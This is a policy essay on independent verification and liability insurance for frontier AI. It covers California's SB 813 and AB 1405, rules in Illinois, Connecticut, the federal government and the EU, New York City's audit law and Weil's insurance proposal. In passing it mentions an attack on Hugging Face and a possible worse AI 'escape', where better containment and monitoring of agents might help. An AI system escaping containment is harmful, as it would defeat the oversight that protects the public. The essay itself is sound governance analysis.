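Letting developers choose their verifiers can cause trouble even if every verifier is honest. Suppose there are five verifiers, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing an unsafe model by mistake. A developer that must accept the first verdict has a 10% chance of getting an unsafe model through, but one that can hire all five and show the government only a favourable report has a 41% chance. Revoking licences wouldn't help, since no verifier has done anything wrong. The government could instead require developers to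 register each verifier before the work starts, and require verifiers to send it every result.

Proponents reply that the government sets the required outcome, so verifiers can compete only over how to reach it, and a verifier that lets clients fall short loses its licence. Freedman and Hadfield also point out that aircraft makers, drug companies and listed companies don't make the final judgment on their own products or accounts. The drug comparison is weaker than it seems, because a public agency approves drugs and manufacturers can't choose a different one. Financial auditing is a closer comparison, since companies choose and pay their auditors, but Arthur Andersen, which Enron chose and paid, approved Enron's misleading accounts.

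### Who can tell that a verifier is lenient

The proponents' reply works only if the government notices leniency, and it can't reliably do that by counting serious accidents when they are rare. Suppose each client of a strict verifier has a 1% chance per year of causing a serious accident, and each client of a lenient one has a 3% chance. If each verifier oversees five developers for four years, the strict one has an 82% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one still has a 54% chance.

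The regulator would have to look at near misses and at the quality of the verifiers' tests, which takes much of the expertise it was trying to get from them. Supervising verifiers should still need fewer specialists than testing every model, because officials can re-check a sample of the work. The reduction in specialists is large in an industry with thousands of companies and a few verifiers, but smaller for the most advanced AI, where there may be only a dozen or so developers.

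A related worry is whether verifiers would be competent. BSA, which represents software companies, opposed SB 813, arguing that any such system depends on the quality of the assessors and that it was too early to single out particular benchmarks and methods. BSA's members could have to pay for audits, which gives it a reason to object, but its concern is consistent with the shortage of specialists that Brundage and colleagues describe. Freedman and Hadfield answer that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the large audit and cybersecurity firms already have much of the expertise, and lack only a system that rewards them for using it independently.

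### California's two laws

AI Frontiers reported that California's SB 813 had failed. The legislature later passed a much-changed version, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed along with AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

From 1 January 2029, the California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026) allows only registered auditors to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", defined as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. This definition might not cover accident investigations or tests of how well a model can hack.

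The California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) adds a higher, voluntary tier. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as IVOs if they can show expertise in assessing AI risks, but nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop or operate AI in California. The law also sets no safety outcome. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether the applicant is qualified. A mid-2026 version would have had a state commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law includes neither. California has therefore enacted a form of licensing without the required outcomes or the duty to hire a verifier that would give a licence its force in a regulatory market.

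The developer picks and pays. An IVO may charge it reasonable market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. The main independence rules for registered auditors are:

- An auditor may not take the job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count.
- It may not audit its own work.
- It may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
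- Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the developer while they are taking part in the audit.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor can start work there as soon as the audit ends. A ban on fees tied to results also leaves auditors with a larger incentive to please the developer, because it can hire a different auditor the next year.

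Some existing arrangements would test these rules. Accenture is a heavy user of Anthropic's programming tool, and the agency would have to decide whether this relationship is likely to impair Accenture's judgement. IVOs must also have no operational dependence on the company they assess. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR could probably have afforded to pay for the credits, which were worth about 3% of the contributions it received in 2024, but only OpenAI could provide access to its internal records.

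The auditor gives its report to the developer, and neither law requires anyone to publish it. The report must list any deficiencies and suitable remedies, and describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This is useful to a developer that wants to improve, but customers may never see the report. An IVO's yearly report to the state covers its methods, governance and funding, but need not include its findings about any developer.

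If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. The agency will also take complaints from the public, but useful ones will probably come from people who worked on the audit, because outsiders can't easily judge a report they haven't seen. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees from retaliation if they report violations. Licensed accountants instead meet the law's independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

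Running the register could be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. If 50 registered auditors split the lower amount equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. That fee would be negligible for Accenture but substantial for a small nonprofit.

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the register by 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

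### What an audit is worth in court

The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified products, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). An amended version instead had courts presume that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The signed law offers a much smaller reward than immunity, treating the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

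The table shows how much these changes could matter in a case where an injured person claims $100 million and would have a 50% chance of winning if there had been no audit. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in court | Chance that the developer loses | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence | 0% | $50 million |
| Amended version | Presumption of reasonable care | 30% | $20 million |
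| Signed law | One piece of evidence among others | 45% | $5 million |

A stronger legal reward would persuade more developers to volunteer for audits. But developers would also be willing to pay more for an easy pass, and people injured because of a verifier's mistake would go without compensation. The signed law largely avoids both dangers, but it still depends on developers volunteering, and it removed most of their reason to do so.

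The wording also refers to whether an audit took place, not whether the developer passed. A law firm's article on Mondaq says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but calls the exact meaning unclear. An audit could also hurt a developer. If the auditor reported a fault and the developer left it unfixed until it harmed someone, the injured person's lawyers would want to show the jury that report. A developer that expects bad findings may prefer no audit, or one so narrow that it is unlikely to find anything.

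### The proposed duty in California

Newsom's order also asked for advice on stricter rules, including audits by IVOs based inside large developers and independent verification of the safety documents that developers file. The resulting report, published on 16 November 2026, recommends that the state set baseline standards and that large developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and use. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. The standards and the testing requirement would supply the outcomes and the duty that SB 813 lacks. Giving regulators the unredacted findings would also go further than Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, under which the unredacted report goes only to a committee of OpenAI's own foundation.

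The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting developers hire auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. METR takes no money from developers, so his remark suggests banning payment would not be enough to remove that pressure.

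*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) names Hadfield as one of the four outside experts who advised on the report. Having the state assign verifiers would change her original design considerably. It would remove the developer's power to reward a lenient verifier, as it did for factories in Gujarat, but verifiers would no longer win clients by inventing better tests. To keep that incentive, the state would have to give more work to verifiers with better records, which would again require officials to recognise good work.

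The experts also propose a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing project. This would tax audits, which the state wants more of. Even if audits are compulsory, developers could reduce the charge by arranging shorter ones, unless the state fixes their scope.

None of this was law on 23 November, when Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that he wanted the legislature to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators were due back on 7 December.

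### Audit rules elsewhere

Illinois already requires major developers of the most advanced models to have an independent outside audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law in July 2026 as part of SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Unlike in California, a developer in Illinois therefore can't avoid an audit when it expects a bad result.

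A Connecticut law passed in the spring of 2026 lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) for a pilot lasting several years. AI Frontiers reports that certification will help a company in court without shielding it completely. The limit of five should make the verifiers easier to supervise, and the state can end or change the pilot if it goes badly. However, a few years may be too short to show whether certified systems cause less harm, especially if few companies take part. Companies that expect to pass are also the most likely to apply, so a better safety record among them wouldn't prove that certification had made them safer. Virginia has only had a state commission study the approach.

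The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit the companies' risk management and report to federal overseers. Freedman and Hadfield say the IVOs would also judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. This is a more demanding test than checking whether the company follows its own framework, because a company that promises little can easily keep its promises.

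The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate any model that could pose a systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The developer appoints these evaluators. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, in which case its risk assessment must allow for the extra uncertainty. The search exception is sensible while specialists are scarce, but a developer could exploit it by offering terms so restrictive that no qualified evaluator accepts. Following the code helps a developer show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission can enforce with fines.

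The table compares these rules with the White House Accord. Dashes mark terms that are unclear.

| Rule | Who must have an audit | Who picks and pays | Independence required | What a good result earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Developer | No impairing interests; no fee tied to the result | The audit counts as evidence in court |
| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | Developer, typically | State approval of the IVO | Some help in court |
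| Illinois, SB 315 | Major developers, every year | – | Independent third party | Compliance with the law |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Largest developers | Developer, typically | Federal licence | – |
| EU code | Signatories with models of systemic risk, with exceptions | Developer appoints | Qualified and independent | Help in showing compliance with the AI Act |
| White House Accord | Nobody by law; six companies promised | Company | External auditor | No legal benefit |

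### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies promised to maintain internal controls, use an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it as it stands.

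A company that breaks the accord risks mainly its reputation, and only if someone finds out. Each company can also decide what counts as external auditing, which could mean giving an auditor access to every training run or only a summary of its procedures. But the accord has the advantage of speed. OpenAI cited it less than two months later when announcing its agreements with four outside evaluators.

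Consumer law might also give the promise some indirect legal force. If a company tells customers that it follows the accord and doesn't, a prosecutor could argue that it misled them. California's suit against OpenAI already uses consumer law to challenge the company's statements about safety. The risk of such a suit gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

### Evidence from New York City

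New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, is a test of compulsory audits. Since July 2023, employers that choose staff with certain automated tools have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

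In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5% of the total, and notices from 13. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

These numbers don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. An employer that decides its recruiters give more weight to interviews needs no audit. Outsiders can't see how the recruiters decide, so they can't tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The employer's discretion may also explain the high ratios, because an employer with a poor result has a strong reason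 to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it. The tools might be fair, but the published audits aren't enough to show it.

Laws about advanced AI can give companies less room to decide whether they are covered. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act identifies large developers partly by their revenue and the computing power they use in training, which are harder for a company to redefine than the weight it gives an interview. A regulator could also list these developers by name, since there are so few. But the same problem could return inside each company if a law lets developers decide which models or internal uses an audit covers.

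Enforcement was weak too. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

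That gap supports the worry about who will oversee the verifiers. City officials missed most of the potential violations even though they mainly had to check whether companies had posted the right documents. An agency supervising IVOs would have to catch subtler problems, such as a deception test that was too easy or an auditor who had examined the wrong training run.

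## Liability insurance as a check on developers and evaluators

An insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay for the resulting harm, whereas the New York officials who missed most of the potential violations lost no money, and a private verifier that passes an unsafe model may lose none either. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, uses this difference to argue in his July 2026 essay for AI Frontiers that compulsory liability insurance should replace verifiers whom developers choose and pay.

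### How the proposal works

The scheme has six steps:

1. The law makes a developer liable for harm that its AI causes to other people.
2. The government requires the developer to carry a minimum amount of liability cover, and checks that insurers are solvent and follow rules of conduct.
3. The insurer assesses the developer, using its own specialists or an independent evaluator that it hires.
4. It sets a yearly premium based on the computing power used in training, the test results and how widely the developer deploys its models. It charges more where the evidence is unclear.
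5. It monitors the developer during the year and can refuse to continue the cover unless the developer fixes a problem. A major change, such as a new frontier training run, triggers a fresh assessment.
6. If the AI causes harm, the insurer pays the claims up to the policy's limit.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company that owes nothing for an accident has nothing to insure. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares advanced AI with blasting or keeping a tiger, where the law makes people pay for harm even if they were careful.

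Suppose an insurer promises to pay up to $1 billion and has a 2% chance each year of having to pay all of it. Ignoring costs and profit, the right premium is $20 million. If a lenient evaluator puts the chance at 0.5%, the insurer charges $5 million and loses $15 million a year on average. If an overcautious evaluator puts it at 4%, the insurer asks for $40 million and a rival takes the client. The insurer therefore has a reason to hire accurate evaluators, which gives evaluators who want its business a reason to be accurate.

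Refusing access can also raise the developer's premium. If the insurer can tell only that the chance lies between 1% and 3%, it can charge for 3%, which costs the developer an extra $10 million a year.

These incentives work slowly when accidents are rare. With a 2% yearly chance of a claim, an insurer has a 90% chance of going five years without one, however little it charges. Its managers could collect bonuses for those years before a loss occurs. Developers would also still choose their insurers, and may choose the lowest quote. If five honest insurers estimate the right premium with a typical error of 20%, the lowest quote will on average be about 23% too low. An experienced insurer can add a margin, but one that wants to grow quickly may not. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to win customers. Trout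 works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance.

### When the developer can't pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award, and liability does not fully deter such a company. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is at most $100 million a year. A precaution that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would save the public $500 million a year in expected harm but save the developer at most $50 million, so the developer would have no financial reason to take it.

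Such a company has little reason to insure itself voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover damages it could not pay anyway. Compulsory cover makes it pay for those damages in advance, through its premiums. The table assumes that premiums equal expected payouts, and that the developer pays what it can from its own assets once the cover runs out.

| Required cover | Premium | Developer's total expected cost | Share of expected harm |
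|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | 10% |
| $300 million | $0.3 million | $100.3 million | 10% |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $120 million | 12% |
| $300 billion | $300 million | $400 million | 40% |
| $900 billion, if the insurer can pay | $900 million | $1 billion | 100% |
| $900 billion, if the insurer has only $50 billion | $50 million | $150 million | 15% |

At $300 billion of cover, the precaution just pays for itself, provided the insurer notices it and cuts the premium to match. Only $900 billion of cover would close the whole gap. But an insurer with $50 billion can lose no more than that, so competition could push its premium down to $50 million. The insurer would then be judgment-proof too. Solvency rules should stop it from promising money it doesn't have, but they can't create an insurer with $900 billion.

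Weil accepts this limit and applies his requirement only to the "insurable layer", meaning harm that private capital can pay for. That weakens the judgment-proof argument as applied to the richest developers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper sponsored by Fathom, relays a report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. OpenAI could pay that much itself, so compulsory cover of this amount would be useful for a company of its size mainly because an insurer would inspect the company. For a start-up with few assets, the cover would also provide money for claims that the company could not pay itself.

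Evidence from other industries supports the theory. Trout cites studies of environmental harm that found a strong judgment-proof effect. He also cites a 2019 study of drilling companies by Judson Boomhower, which found that compulsory insurance could improve outcomes. A government could instead require companies to hold more assets. Trout writes that, in theory, asset requirements may work better when a company's actions mainly affect how likely an accident is, and insurance may work better when those actions mainly affect how severe it is.

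### When insurance makes a developer less careful

Insurance can also weaken a developer's reasons for caution, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose the same developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $5 billion in harm and could pay the full damages. A precaution that costs $20 million and halves the chance would save it $25 million in expected damages, so without insurance it takes the precaution. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the precaution saves it nothing. Requiring the developer to pay part of each claim helps, but in this example it would have to bear at least 80% of the loss for the precaution to be worthwhile.

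An insurer that can see the precaution avoids this problem by cutting the premium by $25 million. The scheme therefore relies on insurers inspecting developers well, especially for accidents that developers could afford to pay for themselves. Trout favours a narrower requirement that covers only catastrophic harm, and would bar developers from insuring themselves through a wholly owned subsidiary, known as a pure captive. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives. A captive might satisfy a loosely written law without giving anyone outside the company a reason to examine the company.

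### What the insurance histories show

Weil's main example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organisation that tests and certifies products. He argues that it earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who lost money when it made mistakes. Early records partly support him. Schulte (2011), in *Fire Protection History*, reproduces a 1912 speech by the president of the National Board of Fire Underwriters, who said that the board had paid for UL's buildings and took no rent or dividends. But he also said that manufacturers paid a share of the operating costs for tests of their own products. UL's 1901 charter had already provided for contracts with manufacturers, according to *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. The early UL therefore had both financial backing from insurers and clients who paid for tests, which suggests that who controls a laboratory may matter as much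 as who pays its fees.

By 1999 more than 90% of UL's revenue came from companies paying for tests. Los Angeles Times' *UL Drawing Fire on Product-Safety Tests* (1999), a Washington Post investigation, describes an approved fire sprinkler that failed 30% of the time and smoke detectors that passed UL's test but did not sound in real fires. UL tested toasters for fire risk without food in them, although trapped bagels and pastries had been starting fires. Many experts blamed UL's funding model. UL replied that it was completely independent and that very few approved products were seriously hazardous, and even its sharpest critics called its work valuable. Weil thinks UL's present arrangement works because buyers want safe products for themselves. The sprinklers are a problem for that argument, since buyers had good reason to want them to work but could not see the defect until a fire.

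Car insurance gives Weil a closer example of insurers paying for tests. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, and CSIS credits its crash-test ratings with shaping vehicle design for decades. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says insurers' work on crash ratings and airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. Better roads and medicine could also explain part of that fall, so the figure doesn't measure what the ratings achieved. The comparison with AI is also weakened by the fact that drivers buy the insurance, so a carmaker can't punish a strict rating by switching insurers. Under Weil's scheme, the developer being assessed is also the insurer's customer.

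Boiler insurers inspected the boilers they insured. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* quotes an insurer's 1869 report that only one of the 2,500 boilers in its care had suffered even slight damage that month, and that it had paid for the repair. But this is the company's own account, and national figures show no clear improvement. Munich Re, which owns the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, states that American boilers exploded almost once every four days in the 1850s, or about 90 times a year. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* cites Hartford's records of 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880, 14 years after the company was founded. The number of boilers had also grown, so the total could have risen even if insured boilers became safer.

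Britain had voluntary boiler inspection from 1854, when the Manchester Steam Users' Association began checking its members' boilers and guaranteeing its work. Even so, boiler explosions killed 617 people between 1864 and 1874, according to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes a complaint that factory boilers, often run by inexperienced workers, were not inspected at all. Measuring how much inspection helped would require comparing explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers. But the complaint supports making insurance compulsory, since a voluntary scheme can miss the most careless owners.

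Nuclear power is the nearest precedent for insuring against very large accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with government support. Weil uses it to show that insurers can price the risk of reactors that have never melted down, while CSIS emphasises that private insurers had refused to cover commercial reactors at any price utilities could pay. Both can be true, because private insurers covered only a limited layer of the risk and left the rest to others.

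Trout reports that by the 1970s those insurers expected one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which was roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate means an incident every four years, and the government's means one every 200 years. Trout also gives insurers much of the credit for the large fall in critical incidents since then, but a federal regulator was monitoring every plant too. CSIS adds that everyone knows where the roughly 100 reactors are, while thousands of businesses may be running the same AI model.

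### Pricing a risk without a record

Insurers normally use past losses to set premiums, but AI's loss record is short and erratic. CSIS lists losses from AI-generated falsehoods and related disputes ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that many incidents will stay secret and that old data will become less useful as the technology changes.

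Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and cyberattacks before they had good records, by pricing cautiously. Trout adds that testers can stress an AI system quickly and cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear plant. Tests can reveal how a system fails, but they are less useful for estimating how often it will fail in use or how much the failures will cost. Laws requiring companies to report incidents would help with both estimates. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend such laws, as does CSIS, although they disagree about how much insurance can achieve.

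Many losses could also happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million because of an AI fault. If the faults are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $200 million. If the businesses all use one model and a single fault would affect every one of them, the insurer usually pays nothing but has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. The average is still $100 million, but the insurer needs far more capital. An insurer of the model's developer could limit its own loss by capping the policy, but victims would then have to recover the rest of their losses elsewhere.

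### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the most worrying precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff found that many insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a company had set up its encryption. These insurers mostly set premiums by a client's revenue or industry, so clients gained little from better security. Closer inspection might have annoyed clients and driven them to a competitor, just as a strict verifier risks losing clients. Insurers also supplied lawyers who sometimes kept the causes of an attack out of written records, which reduced the client's liability without making another attack less likely.

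Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' caution with making that precaution standard. Its wider use is encouraging but doesn't show that insurance reduced attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that insurers often lack good evidence about which precautions work, even in their own claims records.

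Trout also argues that a premium can help even when the insurer can't judge a client's precautions. If the premium rises with the scale of deployment, a developer has a reason to deploy less while the risk remains high. But two developers deploying at the same scale would pay the same, so the premium wouldn't reward the more careful one. To avoid the problem with lawyers, Trout recommends liability that doesn't require proof of negligence, since hiding evidence of carelessness would then do less to protect the client.

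### Harm that nobody can insure

Some harm is too large for any of these arrangements. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls such harm "practically non-compensable" because no plausible policy would cover the damages. His examples are human extinction, a disaster that leaves no working courts, and an accident that kills a million people. In these cases, an insurer has little more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he proposes three further tools.

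One is shared liability, under which every frontier developer pays part of the damages when any of them causes a catastrophe. The Price-Anderson Act does this with reactor operators. If five developers worth $100 billion each shared the liability in the earlier example, victims could collect up to $500 billion. The developer that took the risk would still expect to lose at most $100 million. The other four would together expect to lose $400 million from that risk, which would give them a strong reason to make the developer more careful. They would need some power to do so.

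A mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, could give them that power. Trout recommends one because it could inspect members, charge riskier ones more, and pay for safety research that benefits them all. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, agrees that liability alone is a poor way to get such research funded. A mutual run by developers might still be lenient with its members, particularly about harm that would fall mostly on outsiders and exceed what the mutual could pay.

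The government could also provide a public backstop by paying for losses above a certain level. In one plan described by CSIS, private insurance covers about the first $500 million, an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars pays next, and the government covers losses beyond that. If the government charges nothing for its layer, it subsidizes developers' risk-taking. Trout (2024) instead proposes a compulsory government scheme with fees based on each developer's risk. In the example, a fee of $900 million a year for $900 billion of cover would close the gap. But the government would have to estimate the risk correctly. If it put the chance at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, it would charge only $90 million. Trout notes that governments are themselves judgment-proof against existential risks.

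Weil's third tool is punitive damages for near misses, which make a developer pay for a catastrophe it almost caused while a court can still collect the money. Suppose the developer has a 5% chance each year of a near miss, and each near miss has a 2% chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe. Since $900 billion of that harm would go unpaid, a court could charge 2% of it, or $18 billion, for each near miss. The developer could afford this, and its expected cost would rise by $900 million a year, which equals the expected unpaid harm.

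But the court would have to estimate that 2% for an event that didn't happen. If it chose 0.2%, the damages would fall to $1.8 billion. Such heavy damages would also give a developer a strong reason to hide near misses, since hiding one would save it $18 billion. In the earlier examples, the fines under California's or the EU's current rules are far too small to offset that.

Weil argues that ordinary insurance would reduce extreme risks too, because precautions such as stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents prevent both small and large accidents. The attack on Hugging Face supports his argument, since better containment might have stopped it and would also help in a far worse escape. But insurers would give little or no discount for a precaution that helped only against an extreme catastrophe.

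### The market in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have so far mostly tried to limit their exposure to AI. In January 2026, the organisation that writes standard American policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI from general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. The insurer Berkley wrote a broader exclusion, for any claim arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose its cover merely because someone accused it of using AI. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage.

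Not every insurer uses the approved exclusions. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply them, and the law firm Jones Day, in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), argues that many traditional policies still cover AI losses. Leading cyber insurers have started to cover AI explicitly. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, and that some policies exclude a single failure that affects many customers at once.

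Specialist policies are also small. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, another AI insurer, says in the article that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in describing demand as strong, but the low limits elsewhere in the market support his point about supply. A law that required billions in cover today could therefore stop developers from operating, push them into captive insurers or force the government to provide the insurance.

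AIUC insures clients for up to $50 million each if they are certified under AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents. Outsiders test clients' systems every quarter. This is close to Weil's idea of an insurer that takes evaluations into account, though on a much smaller scale. Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* predicts that insurance can do for AI what it did for fire safety, but Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC and have a product to sell. Better evidence would be fewer losses among certified clients than among similar companies without certification.

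AIUC also has personal ties to organisations it might depend on for evaluations. One co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, sits on the board of METR and was once its chief operating officer. Another, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic. An insurer has a financial reason to want accurate findings, but such ties could still affect which evaluators it hires and which developers it trusts.

Existing insurance may also influence executives. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that such insurance could strengthen the voluntary accord developers signed in September. If staff report a safety problem internally under the accord, an insurer might in some cases use that report to deny directors cover for their personal liability. Executives would then have a reason to fix the problems staff report, but also to discourage staff from putting them in writing.
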